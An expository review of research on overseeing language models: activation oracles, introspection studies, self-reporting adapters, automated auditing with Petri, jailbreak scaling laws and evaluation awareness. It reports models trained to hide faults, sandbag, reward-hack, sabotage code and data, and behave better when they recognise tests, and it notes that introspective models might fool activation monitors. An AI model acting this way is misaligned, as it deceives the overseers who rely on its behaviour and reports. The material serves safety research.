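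Explaining a model's neurons does not require a frontier model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) to describe every neuron in a model of the same size from Llama, Meta's family of openly available models. Its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. As with OpenAI's code critic, special training achieved much of what one might have expected to require a bigger model. However, stricter tests had already shown that good automated scores are only weak evidence that a description is accurate.

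### Asking questions about activations

A person investigating a model usually wants to answer a specific question, such as whether it is hiding something, and descriptions of thousands of neurons don't answer it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer such questions directly. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The researchers record the target's activations, insert them into the oracle's input and ask a question in plain English.

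The oracle learned from about a million examples of simple tasks. It had to use only the activations to answer questions, such as whether a film review was positive or what tone the target had been told to use, and to predict the words just before or after a passage.

The team tested the oracle on models with planted secrets, so the right answers were known. Twenty of these models had learned to play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers gave the oracle activations recorded while the model gave a harmless reply, then asked the oracle for the word. It was right 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. The oracle had never trained on activations from a model with a planted secret, so it had learned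 something fairly general.

Across four kinds of task, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that looks inside the model. A text-only method beat them on one of the four. The best text-only method for extracting secrets was to make the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

An oracle can also score well without revealing anything that isn't already in the target's input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct that text from the activations and then answer from it. The Taboo test avoids this problem because the secret word appears nowhere in the text. In ordinary use, current oracles also tend to be vague and to invent things, and users can't easily tell when this has happened.

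An oracle may also miss a fault that was already present in the model that supplied its training activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues trained one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle readily detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own model's, and the pattern recurred in 20 models with secret words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also concerns such blind spots, in oracles that differed only in which model had supplied their training activations. A developer with a suspect model may therefore need an older or cleaner version of it to train a reliable oracle, but if the fault arose early in training, there may be no clean version.

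### Checking a translation by reversing it

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces known answers with a test of whether the explanation preserves the information in the activation. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

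If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The result is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting that average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The versions trained on three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

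Two models trained together could succeed by using a private code, such as an order of paragraphs that carries information no human reader would notice. To test for this, the team shuffled the points in the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, though. The explanations contained false claims about the text the target model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers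 can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no similar record for checking claims about what a model believed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations of beliefs and plans indirectly. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation indicated that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited version, and pushed the model's activations in the corresponding direction. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. This test provided causal evidence, which GPT-4's neuron explanations had lacked.

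In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could read these examples directly, so they could confirm this explanation without trusting the verbaliser. Anthropic also gave the verbaliser's explanations to an auditing agent, which found the root cause of a planted fault more often than agents without them.

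The version for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three Claude models, did best on four of five tests with known answers. But the researchers trained the three versions for different lengths of time and at different intensities, so they warn against treating this as a comparison of scale.

Two other papers varied the explainer while keeping the target the same. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used explainers with 0.6, 4, 8 and 24 billion parameters to describe activations from one Llama model, and the descriptions improved steadily with size. The explainers came from three families, so size was not the only difference. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) used only Alibaba's Qwen models as explainers. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, was usually the best, but the one with 8 billion did not consistently beat the one with 4 billion. Size mattered most for recovering specific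 facts and hardly at all for assigning a passage to a broad category.

Larger explainers therefore tend to extract more information from the same activations, but these experiments, like most tests of critics, did not also increase the size of the target model.

### Separating introspection from guesswork

Language models can imitate the many human descriptions of inner life in their training data. This makes a model's answers about itself hard to interpret, though asking for them seems simpler than training a second model to study the first. When a model writes that it was unsure about an answer, it may be describing its own uncertainty or writing what people usually write in that situation.

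Researchers can get around this by planting a state that they know about and the model can't learn about from any text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations on a passage in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control passage. The difference represents something like "all caps". In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

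Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence is internal. A model that works out its state by rereading its own earlier words does not qualify.
- The model has some internal representation *of* the state. A model that blurts out "love" because researchers stimulated the concept has not recognised anything about itself.

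The experiment addresses the second and third conditions well. In successful trials, the model reported the injection, and named something like loudness or shouting, before the injected concept had affected any text it could have read. The fourth condition is harder to test. The model was asked whether it noticed an unusual thought, rather than what it was thinking about, so it had to turn the concept into a "yes". This provides only indirect evidence, and Lindsey does not claim to have directly shown the representation that the fourth condition requires.

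Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when he chose the best layer and strength for the injection. When he injected nothing, Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. This is good evidence that the models weren't just guessing, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The models may have invented the other details in their reports, such as a claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

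In a related experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later said it was an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model's account of what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation.

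Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), these models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Another model can learn a great deal from examples of how a model behaves, so any remaining advantage suggests that the model has access to information the other lacks. The same paper cites Zeng and colleagues (2026), who found that a trained model did not always have this advantage.

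### Training models to describe their habits

An injected thought lasts for one conversation. Oversight would often benefit more from knowing a model's lasting tendencies, such as whether it flatters users or cheats on tests. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report such tendencies.

They first made about 600 altered copies of one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with a known habit. One copy gave worse advice about fire safety, for example, and another made errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these copies, made it describe its own habit. Finally, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on new models with habits that were not part of its training.

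The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden faults, all trained to deny them when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its fault, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next best tool, which used only text, and 44 per cent with the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a developer would still have to find out which of the ten was correct.

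In a further test, one model had learned 52 habits that exploited a reward model's biases, and had learned to keep quiet about them. It disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. But it never stated their shared aim, which was to score well with the reward model, so a reviewer would still have had to work that out from the habits.

False reports are the method's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models without the habits it had been trained on, it often made them report those habits anyway. They also tried it on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform badly to hide their abilities. These models described something like sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses, but other faulty models did so in 15.8 per cent of theirs. One such response therefore only about doubles the odds of sandbagging,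 which would raise a developer's estimate from 5 per cent, for example, to about 10 per cent.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out knowledge the model already has. A very simple adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance, and such a small addition seems unlikely to teach the model a new skill. But they don't claim that the model introspects in the strict sense used by Binder and colleagues.

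In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach and trained models to confess to misbehaviour. A model can only confess accurately to what it knows it did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* points out that a model may sincerely misdescribe its own actions, and that training on one kind of report, such as admitting an error, need not improve its answers to other questions about itself.

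### Are more capable models more self-aware?

Lindsey tested nine Claude models from several generations, and the two most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* adds that less capable models were much worse at noticing injected thoughts, and quotes Lindsey saying the ability "emerged without training". This is the most direct evidence that self-knowledge grows with general capability.

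The trend was not clean, however. Some older models tended to avoid introspective exercises, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better, so a low score could reflect refusal rather than inability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injected thoughts best when acting as the trained assistant. They conclude that the ability comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Newer Claude models differ from older ones in both post-training and general ability, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

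Shenoy and colleagues compared three Qwen models that differed mainly in size. With a trained adapter, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) correctly described 37.7 per cent of the habits planted in it, and the largest (14 billion) described 77.3 per cent. Without an adapter, all three described fewer than 10 per cent, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

These findings are compatible because the Qwen models were far smaller than Claude Opus 4, and noticing a disturbance in the current conversation may be a different skill from describing a lasting habit. The 77.3 per cent also applies only to habits similar to those used in training. On AuditBench, adapters for the same 14-billion-parameter model revealed only about 10 per cent of the habits, and using more than five kinds of training examples did not help. A developer who wants the next model to report its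 own faults should therefore plan to train it to do so.

Greater self-awareness could also make oversight harder. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Every model he tested, regardless of capability, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. A model that can adjust its activations on request might also be able to adjust them to mislead a tool that reads them. Lindsey suggests that introspective models may be capable of more advanced deception.

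### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

An assistant's training rewards it for being helpful and agreeable as well as accurate, so it has competing incentives when asked to explain itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds a separate role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about the assistant. The observer is the same network with the same weights, but it speaks about the assistant in the third person, and training rewards it only for accurate answers. The assistant never sees the questions put to the observer or its replies.

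The researchers trained the observer on two kinds of question. In the first, it was given a user's request and predicted what the assistant would do, such as how its reply would begin. In the second, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and then removed the instruction. The observer answered a question about the reply, such as whether it had followed the user's request. The researchers also trained the network to keep the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

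Claude Haiku 4.5, another AI model, wrote the training answers, and some were flawed. In 15.2 per cent of the examples about hidden traits, the answer quoted a passage that appeared in a different reply to the same request but not in the reply the answer described.

The observer's scores use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

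The table compares the observer with the honesty-trained assistant, which researchers also prompted to be honest. For value leakage, which has three possible answers, the score is an average of three such comparisons.

| Task | What the detector must work out | Cases | Observer | Honesty-trained assistant with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Whether the assistant changed its moral judgement to agree with the user | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
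| Lies under pressure | Whether it changed its answer because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Reward hacking | Whether a proposed action would cheat on a programming test | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| False claims | Whether it falsely claimed to be human or to have run code | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | Which way an irrelevant consequence shifts its estimates | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 |
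| Mean | | | 0.907 | 0.884 |

The researchers identified sycophancy by testing the assistant's behaviour. They asked it whether someone had acted wrongly, using three neutral wordings and sampling several answers to each. If its answer was stable, they asked again with the user taking the opposite view. They recorded sycophancy if at least four of five new answers adopted the user's view. They gave the observer no credit for a fluent explanation unless it matched what the assistant did when they changed the question.

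For value leakage, the assistant estimated quantities such as the number of black spots on all the world's giraffes. The observer had to predict whether the estimates would change if, for instance, a high estimate meant a donation to a bad cause. Transcripts of the original answers don't contain this information, so the observer needs some knowledge of how the assistant would respond.

The observer averaged 0.907, well above methods outside the assistant. GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read only the transcripts, scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. Honesty training raised that score to 0.864, and the added prompt raised it to 0.884.

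The observer's advantage over honesty training depends heavily on one task, value leakage, which involves predicting how irrelevant consequences shift an estimate. On the other four tasks, the honesty-trained assistant with its prompt averages 0.913 and the observer 0.912. The observer had no specially chosen prompt, so it might improve with one. But outside value leakage, the experiment gives little reason to prefer it to an assistant trained and prompted to be honest.

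A detector with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. For the test of lies under pressure, the researchers found 73 lies among 4,056 cases and matched them with 73 honest answers. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest answers, which would be compatible with a score like the observer's. On the original 4,056 cases, it would flag about 51 lies and 797 honest answers, so only 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

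### What sharing weights contributes

The observer can use everything the assistant computes, including information that never appears in the transcript. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same questions about Qwen but without the assistant's weights. The main text gives their mean scores as 0.684 and 0.647, although the highest figure for Inkling-Small in the detailed results is 0.663. With either figure for Inkling-Small, both models scored far below the observer.

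This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing weights. GLM-5.3 received no lessons about Qwen but scored 0.828, well above both trained outsiders. The training may have suited the outsiders badly, or GLM-5.3 may have been a better judge. An outsider that allowed a fairer comparison might score closer to 0.907. Sharing weights also isn't enough without training. The original Qwen scored 0.793, below GLM-5.3, when it read its own transcripts as if they were someone else's.

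Another test measured how well each method predicted the assistant's replies from a user's request. The observer was right 63 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3 48 per cent, but an activation oracle, whose training had included predicting replies, was right 71 per cent of the time. The oracle also works from the assistant's activations, so the result supports looking inside the model in general, but it does not show that the observer is always the best way to do so.

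The observer was less accurate when it reasoned before giving a probability, scoring 0.719 compared with 0.907 without reasoning. Further training on questions with checkable answers roughly tripled the length of its reasoning and raised the score to 0.823, which only matched GLM-5.3's and was still well below 0.907. The researchers suspect that the answer format caused the gap, because they can read the exact probabilities the network assigns to "yes" and "no" when the observer answers directly, but it has to state a single, rougher figure after reasoning.

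This limits how far people can check the observer's work. Its best score comes from a number that gives them no reasoning to examine, and the experiment did not measure the accuracy of its written explanations. As with the yes-or-no verdicts of OpenAI's early summarisers, a reviewer learns that something may be wrong but not what the problem is.

Training the observer unexpectedly made every other method better, on average, at detecting misbehaviour in the retrained assistant. Direct questioning improved most, from 0.776 to 0.892. The assistant may have acquired some of the observer's self-knowledge, its activations may have become easier to decode, or its misbehaviour may have become more obvious. GLM-5.3, which reads only the transcript, improved by just 0.020, so more obvious misbehaviour is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

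The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has merely learned to predict the assistant well. For many purposes, a reliable prediction is useful either way. The difference matters for internal states that have not yet affected behaviour, such as a plan the assistant has never acted on, because training can reward the observer only for answers that somebody can check against what the assistant did.

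Sharing weights could also become a weakness, because training that makes the assistant deceptive may make the observer deceptive too. Training the observer affected the assistant, which shows that the two roles influence each other. The researchers advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because this could teach it to evade the observer. They tested only one model, on transcripts without visible reasoning, and have not yet tried the observer on models trained to hide an objective.

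## Do more capable models make better red-teamers and auditors?

A critic or an observer can only judge behaviour that somebody has produced or thought to ask about. A model may behave well in thousands of ordinary conversations and still lie when the truth would embarrass the company using it, and its developer won't find out until somebody creates such a situation. People used to invent these situations by hand. In automated red-teaming, models do much of the work in a loop:

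1. Propose a situation in which the target might misbehave.
2. Run the target in that situation.
3. Judge what the target did.
4. Revise the situation, or try another.

The approach goes back to 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another and looked for faults in the replies, such as leaked training data (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*).

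A more capable model might design better test situations, act them out more convincingly or judge the results more accurately. But a more capable target may resist more pressure and recognise more tests.

### How Petri conducts an audit

An auditing agent is an AI agent that investigates another model over many steps to find undesirable behaviour. *Petri* (2025) describes a widely used one that Anthropic developed while testing its own models and then released publicly.

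An audit begins with a seed instruction, a few sentences in which a researcher describes a situation. In one published example, the target model recommends investments for the clients of a wealth management firm. The firm's files include a notice that from tomorrow the system will favour high-risk investments, because they earn the firm larger fees. The researcher wants to know whether the target will act to protect its present goals when it thinks nobody can see what it does with the files.

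The auditor, a language model, turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), plays the partner at the firm and invents the tools the target can use. The files aren't real, so when the target opens one, the auditor makes up its contents. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.

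A judge, also a language model, then reads the whole transcript. It picks out quotations and uses them to write a summary and give scores, because it invents fewer details when it has to find its evidence first. By default it scores 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

With Petri, Anthropic's researchers took about 15 minutes to recreate an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning, which had originally taken them more than an afternoon to build. But people still supplied the ideas. According to Anthropic, the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one they were given. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic researchers, who had the easiest access to newer models, still thought up the scenarios themselves before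 running them in Petri, though this doesn't prove that the newer models couldn't have done it.

### Searching for kinds of question

A method that searches for its own test cases relies less on people to invent them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) start from a written description of how a model should behave, then search for categories of question, described in ordinary language, that lead the model to violate that description.

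Fixed sets of test questions miss rare failures. Methods that optimize a single prompt can find failures, but often with strange text that no real user would type. Rahn and colleagues look for categories of prompts that are broad enough to occur in real use and narrow enough to trigger the failure reliably.

For example, suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a request in Portuguese for advice about an elderly parent's savings, and the model gives improper advice in 30 per cent of these. A test of 1,000 random conversations would have about a 3 per cent chance of including one such failure, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 300 a day. Once a search has found the category, a person can write a few dozen such requests and confirm the fault in an hour.

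### What an audit score means

In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 target models on 111 seeds. It used five models from three developers as both auditors and judges, in every combination, which gave 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Anthropic rescaled the judges' scores from a range of 1 to 10 to a range of 0 to 1.

Anthropic warns that these scores mean little in absolute terms, because many seeds give the target no opportunity to show a particular fault. If only ten of the 111 seeds gave a model an opportunity to deceive its user, and it deceived the user as badly as possible in all ten, its average deception score would be 0.09. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds, and researchers also use them to test new training methods.

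Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and newer models, which generally scored better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best.

The reliability of these comparisons depends on the judge. In early experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Different judges agreed less consistently. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's own models lower scores for misalignment than other judges did, and o4-mini tended to choose either 1 or 10 and to score worrying transcripts too low. Averaging over five judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but it can't remove an error that all five share.

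Comparing judges with human readers is a better test. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a later project on making Petri more realistic, had people rate how much a target had shown that it knew it was being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than any judge in the first trial, came closest to the human ratings. This is some evidence that more capable models make better judges, but only of one quality, which a reader can usually find stated in the text.

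Even an accurate score does not show why a model behaved as it did. In Petri's tests, some targets reported their supposed employers to outsiders for wrongdoing. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were partly acting out a familiar story. To test this, they wrote scenarios in which a company secretly dumped clean water into the ocean and the documents stated that the water was safe. Models still sometimes reported the company, though less often. The auditor had produced the behaviour, but people came up with the hypothesis and designed the comparison.

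### Which auditor is best?

Anthropic could not confidently rank any of its five auditors above the others, though GPT-5 seemed better than the rest at auditing Claude Sonnet models. o4-mini had brought out far more misbehaviour than the other auditors under an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, but this advantage did not last. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the target's in about 10 per cent of transcripts. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at length before each step made audits take two to three times as long with no measurable gain.

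The auditor's instructions may therefore have mattered as much as the choice of model. But the five auditors were all strong models released within a few months of one another, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of a large difference in capability.

Nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the 14 targets, so an auditor that brought out more misbehaviour might have been more skilful or might just have applied more pressure. Anthropic found that some auditors in early versions of Petri pressured the target into behaviour that matters only when it arises naturally, while others gave up after one refusal.

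### Audits with planted flaws

Researchers tested activation oracles and introspection adapters with planted flaws, which can also show what an auditor misses. In a blind audit, one team trains a flaw into a model and gives the model to an auditor without revealing the flaw. The auditor investigates and reports its findings, and the first team compares the report with the planted flaw.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested three agents on models with planted behaviours. One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Another wrote behavioural tests on request, and 88 per cent of them measured what they were meant to. The third, an investigator, could talk to the target, analyse data and use interpretability tools, but had the harder job of an open-ended inquiry. It succeeded 13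 per cent of the time, according to an unofficial summary of the paper.

A developer can run many investigators at once. If ten of them each had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 75 per cent of cases. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Somebody would also have to pick out the successful report from among eight or nine wrong ones.

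An auditor's success also depends on its tools. On AuditBench, before Shenoy and colleagues tried their introspection adapters, an investigating agent had done best with tools that used only the target's text. The way researchers had planted a flaw also made a large difference to the agent's success. Models that had learned the flaw from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and training a model more thoroughly to hide its flaw made the audit harder still. Nobody knows which training method produces flaws most like those that arise by accident.

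In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code. The models generally behaved normally elsewhere. The researchers report that a blind audit can catch a model like this. But they had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions or evade the audit, so catching them is a minimum standard for any useful audit.

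Researchers would have to test weaker and stronger auditors on the same flaws to learn whether the stronger ones find more of them. The most systematic evidence on capability comes from a narrower kind of red-teaming, where successes are easier to count.

### The gap between red-teamer and target

Red-teamers often try to get a model to help with requests it should refuse, which is called jailbreaking. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how jailbreaking success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They used 22 models as attackers and 29 as targets, in more than 600 pairs. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and succeeded on a request if any attempt worked. The team first removed the attackers' safety training so that these models would not refuse to take part.

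The team measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Averaged over all targets, attackers' success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. For a given target, success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Unlike most tests of critics, this experiment varied the capability of both attackers and targets, and it found that more capable models were better at attacking and at resisting attacks.

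Panfilov and colleagues summarise the relation with the logit function, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches percentages near 0 and 100 so that a rise from 95 to 98 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 53. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, the capability gap is

*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

and the success rate *s* follows

logit(*s*) = *kδ* + *b*

The typical values across targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. To forecast how human red-teamers will fare, the team assumed that a person would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. Putting that figure into the formula gives these success rates:

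| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human red-teamer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

A red-teamer whose ability stays the same will therefore find less and less as targets improve. If their success rate fell from 64 to 2 per cent, the targets would be safer against that red-teamer, but a stronger attacker might still succeed often. The fall wouldn't show how many weaknesses remained.

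The formula is more encouraging for a developer that upgrades its red-teaming models as often as the models they test. When attacker and target have the same score, the predicted success rate is 31 per cent however capable they are, so upgrading both together keeps the developer's chance of finding faults steady. The same reasoning favours nested oversight, in which each overseer supervises a system only slightly stronger than itself. Outside testers with access only to weaker models face a widening gap between those models and the target.

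These predictions are rough. An exam score is an indirect measure of skill at attack or defence, and four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which in some cases also made the models refuse harmless requests. Human red-teaming also suggests that capability alone doesn't protect a target. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Those trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red-team as they grew, while three other types showed no trend. A capable model may resist attacks well mainly because it has learned its safety training well.

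The relationship between capability and attack success could also change. Better attack methods raised success at a given capability gap between attacker and target, and a weaker model with special training might do better than its exam score predicts, as specially trained code critics did. People also apply what they learn from one successful attack to the next problem, which the automated attackers in this study did not do. Attack success correlated most closely with scores in social sciences such as psychology, perhaps because persuading a model resembles persuading a person, though the correlation doesn't establish this.

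Panfilov and colleagues also tested different judges. More capable judges agreed better with an independent reference judge, but changing the judge hardly affected whether any of the 25 attempts worked. A better judge only helped identify which attempt to submit. If people can check every attempt afterwards, the red-teamer's ability limits what they find. The judge's ability matters more in a long audit with thousands of transcripts, because people can't check them all.

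Jailbreaking a model means overcoming its training to refuse. Many of the faults an auditor looks for, such as flattery or carelessly making things up, involve no such resistance, so a modestly capable auditor may find them in a very capable model. The capability gap between auditor and target should matter more when the target behaves differently because it recognises the test.

### Targets that recognise a test

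Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, auditors will see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of them, a fifth of the true rate.

The simplest measure of whether a model recognises tests is how often it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in one. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. In Anthropic's tests for *Petri 2.0*, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models. These counts set a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.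 They also make newer models' good scores harder to interpret, because some of the improvement could be better behaviour under observation.

Petri's early transcripts contained many clues a model could use to recognize a test. Some messages were dated before the target's training data ended. Anthropic also found that the auditor, when imitating users, used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked nearly six times as many questions per message.

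For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail and added a second model that reads each of the auditor's moves and sends back unrealistic ones. These changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. This is a relative reduction, so a model that had shown awareness in 20 per cent of audits would still show it in about 10 or 11 per cent. For most targets, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same. However, the greater realism meant that some targets missed temptations that appeared late and among ordinary material.

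### Measuring how real a test looks

A test can avoid obvious giveaways and still look artificial, so researchers compare its transcripts with real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript. If the judge could not tell the two transcripts apart, the rate would be 50 per cent.

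In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues told the target to make a program pass an impossible test and not to change the test. Changing it anyway would be reward hacking. Ordinary Petri audits had a realism win rate of 4.6 per cent. The rate rose to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from.

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. Awareness of tests may have had little effect on this kind of cheating. But the judge still recognised the audit about two-thirds of the time, and the researchers suggest a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain a situation is real.

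Borrowed material helps less when the situation is suspicious. In a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it, the win rate with the library was close to zero. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library to the new seed raised it to only 19.3 per cent. The test depends on the threat of shutdown, so an auditor can't remove it. The same judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, so some dangerous situations may look unreal to a model however faithfully an auditor stages them.

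The measure depends on the judge and on how the transcripts are presented. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that judges were more likely to take whichever transcript came second for the real conversation. Changing the order moved the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with the more capable Opus 4.5. After balancing the order, Sonnet 4.5 took the audit for the real conversation in 28 to 45 per cent of pairs, depending on the scenario, and Opus 4.5 did so in 4.4 to 7 per cent. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every real conversation.

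Menon used only ten audits, but the two judges differed widely on the same audits, so a test that fools one model fairly often may hardly fool a stronger one. In a small pilot with Kissane and colleagues' library, no audit fooled Opus 4.5, whereas their figure of 32.8 per cent came from Sonnet 4.5. The next generation of targets could be much harder to deceive.

### Do stronger auditors stage better tests?

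Kissane and colleagues also found that, on ordinary programming tasks, Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5, with or without the library. This supports the view that more capable models make better auditors, but only in terms of realism, because these tasks contained no faults to find.

A later comparison gave less clear results. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* introduced DISH, a system that runs the target inside the software programmers use, so that it receives a real system prompt and tools. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' results. The full paper, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), tested three auditors on 50 ordinary tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as the target. Without DISH, the win rate was 17 per cent for Opus 4.8, 15 or 16 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, depending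 on the wording of the seeds, and 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. With DISH, GPT-5.4 rose to 16 per cent, Opus 4.8 was nearly unchanged at 18 per cent, and Sonnet 4.6 fell to 10 or 11 per cent.

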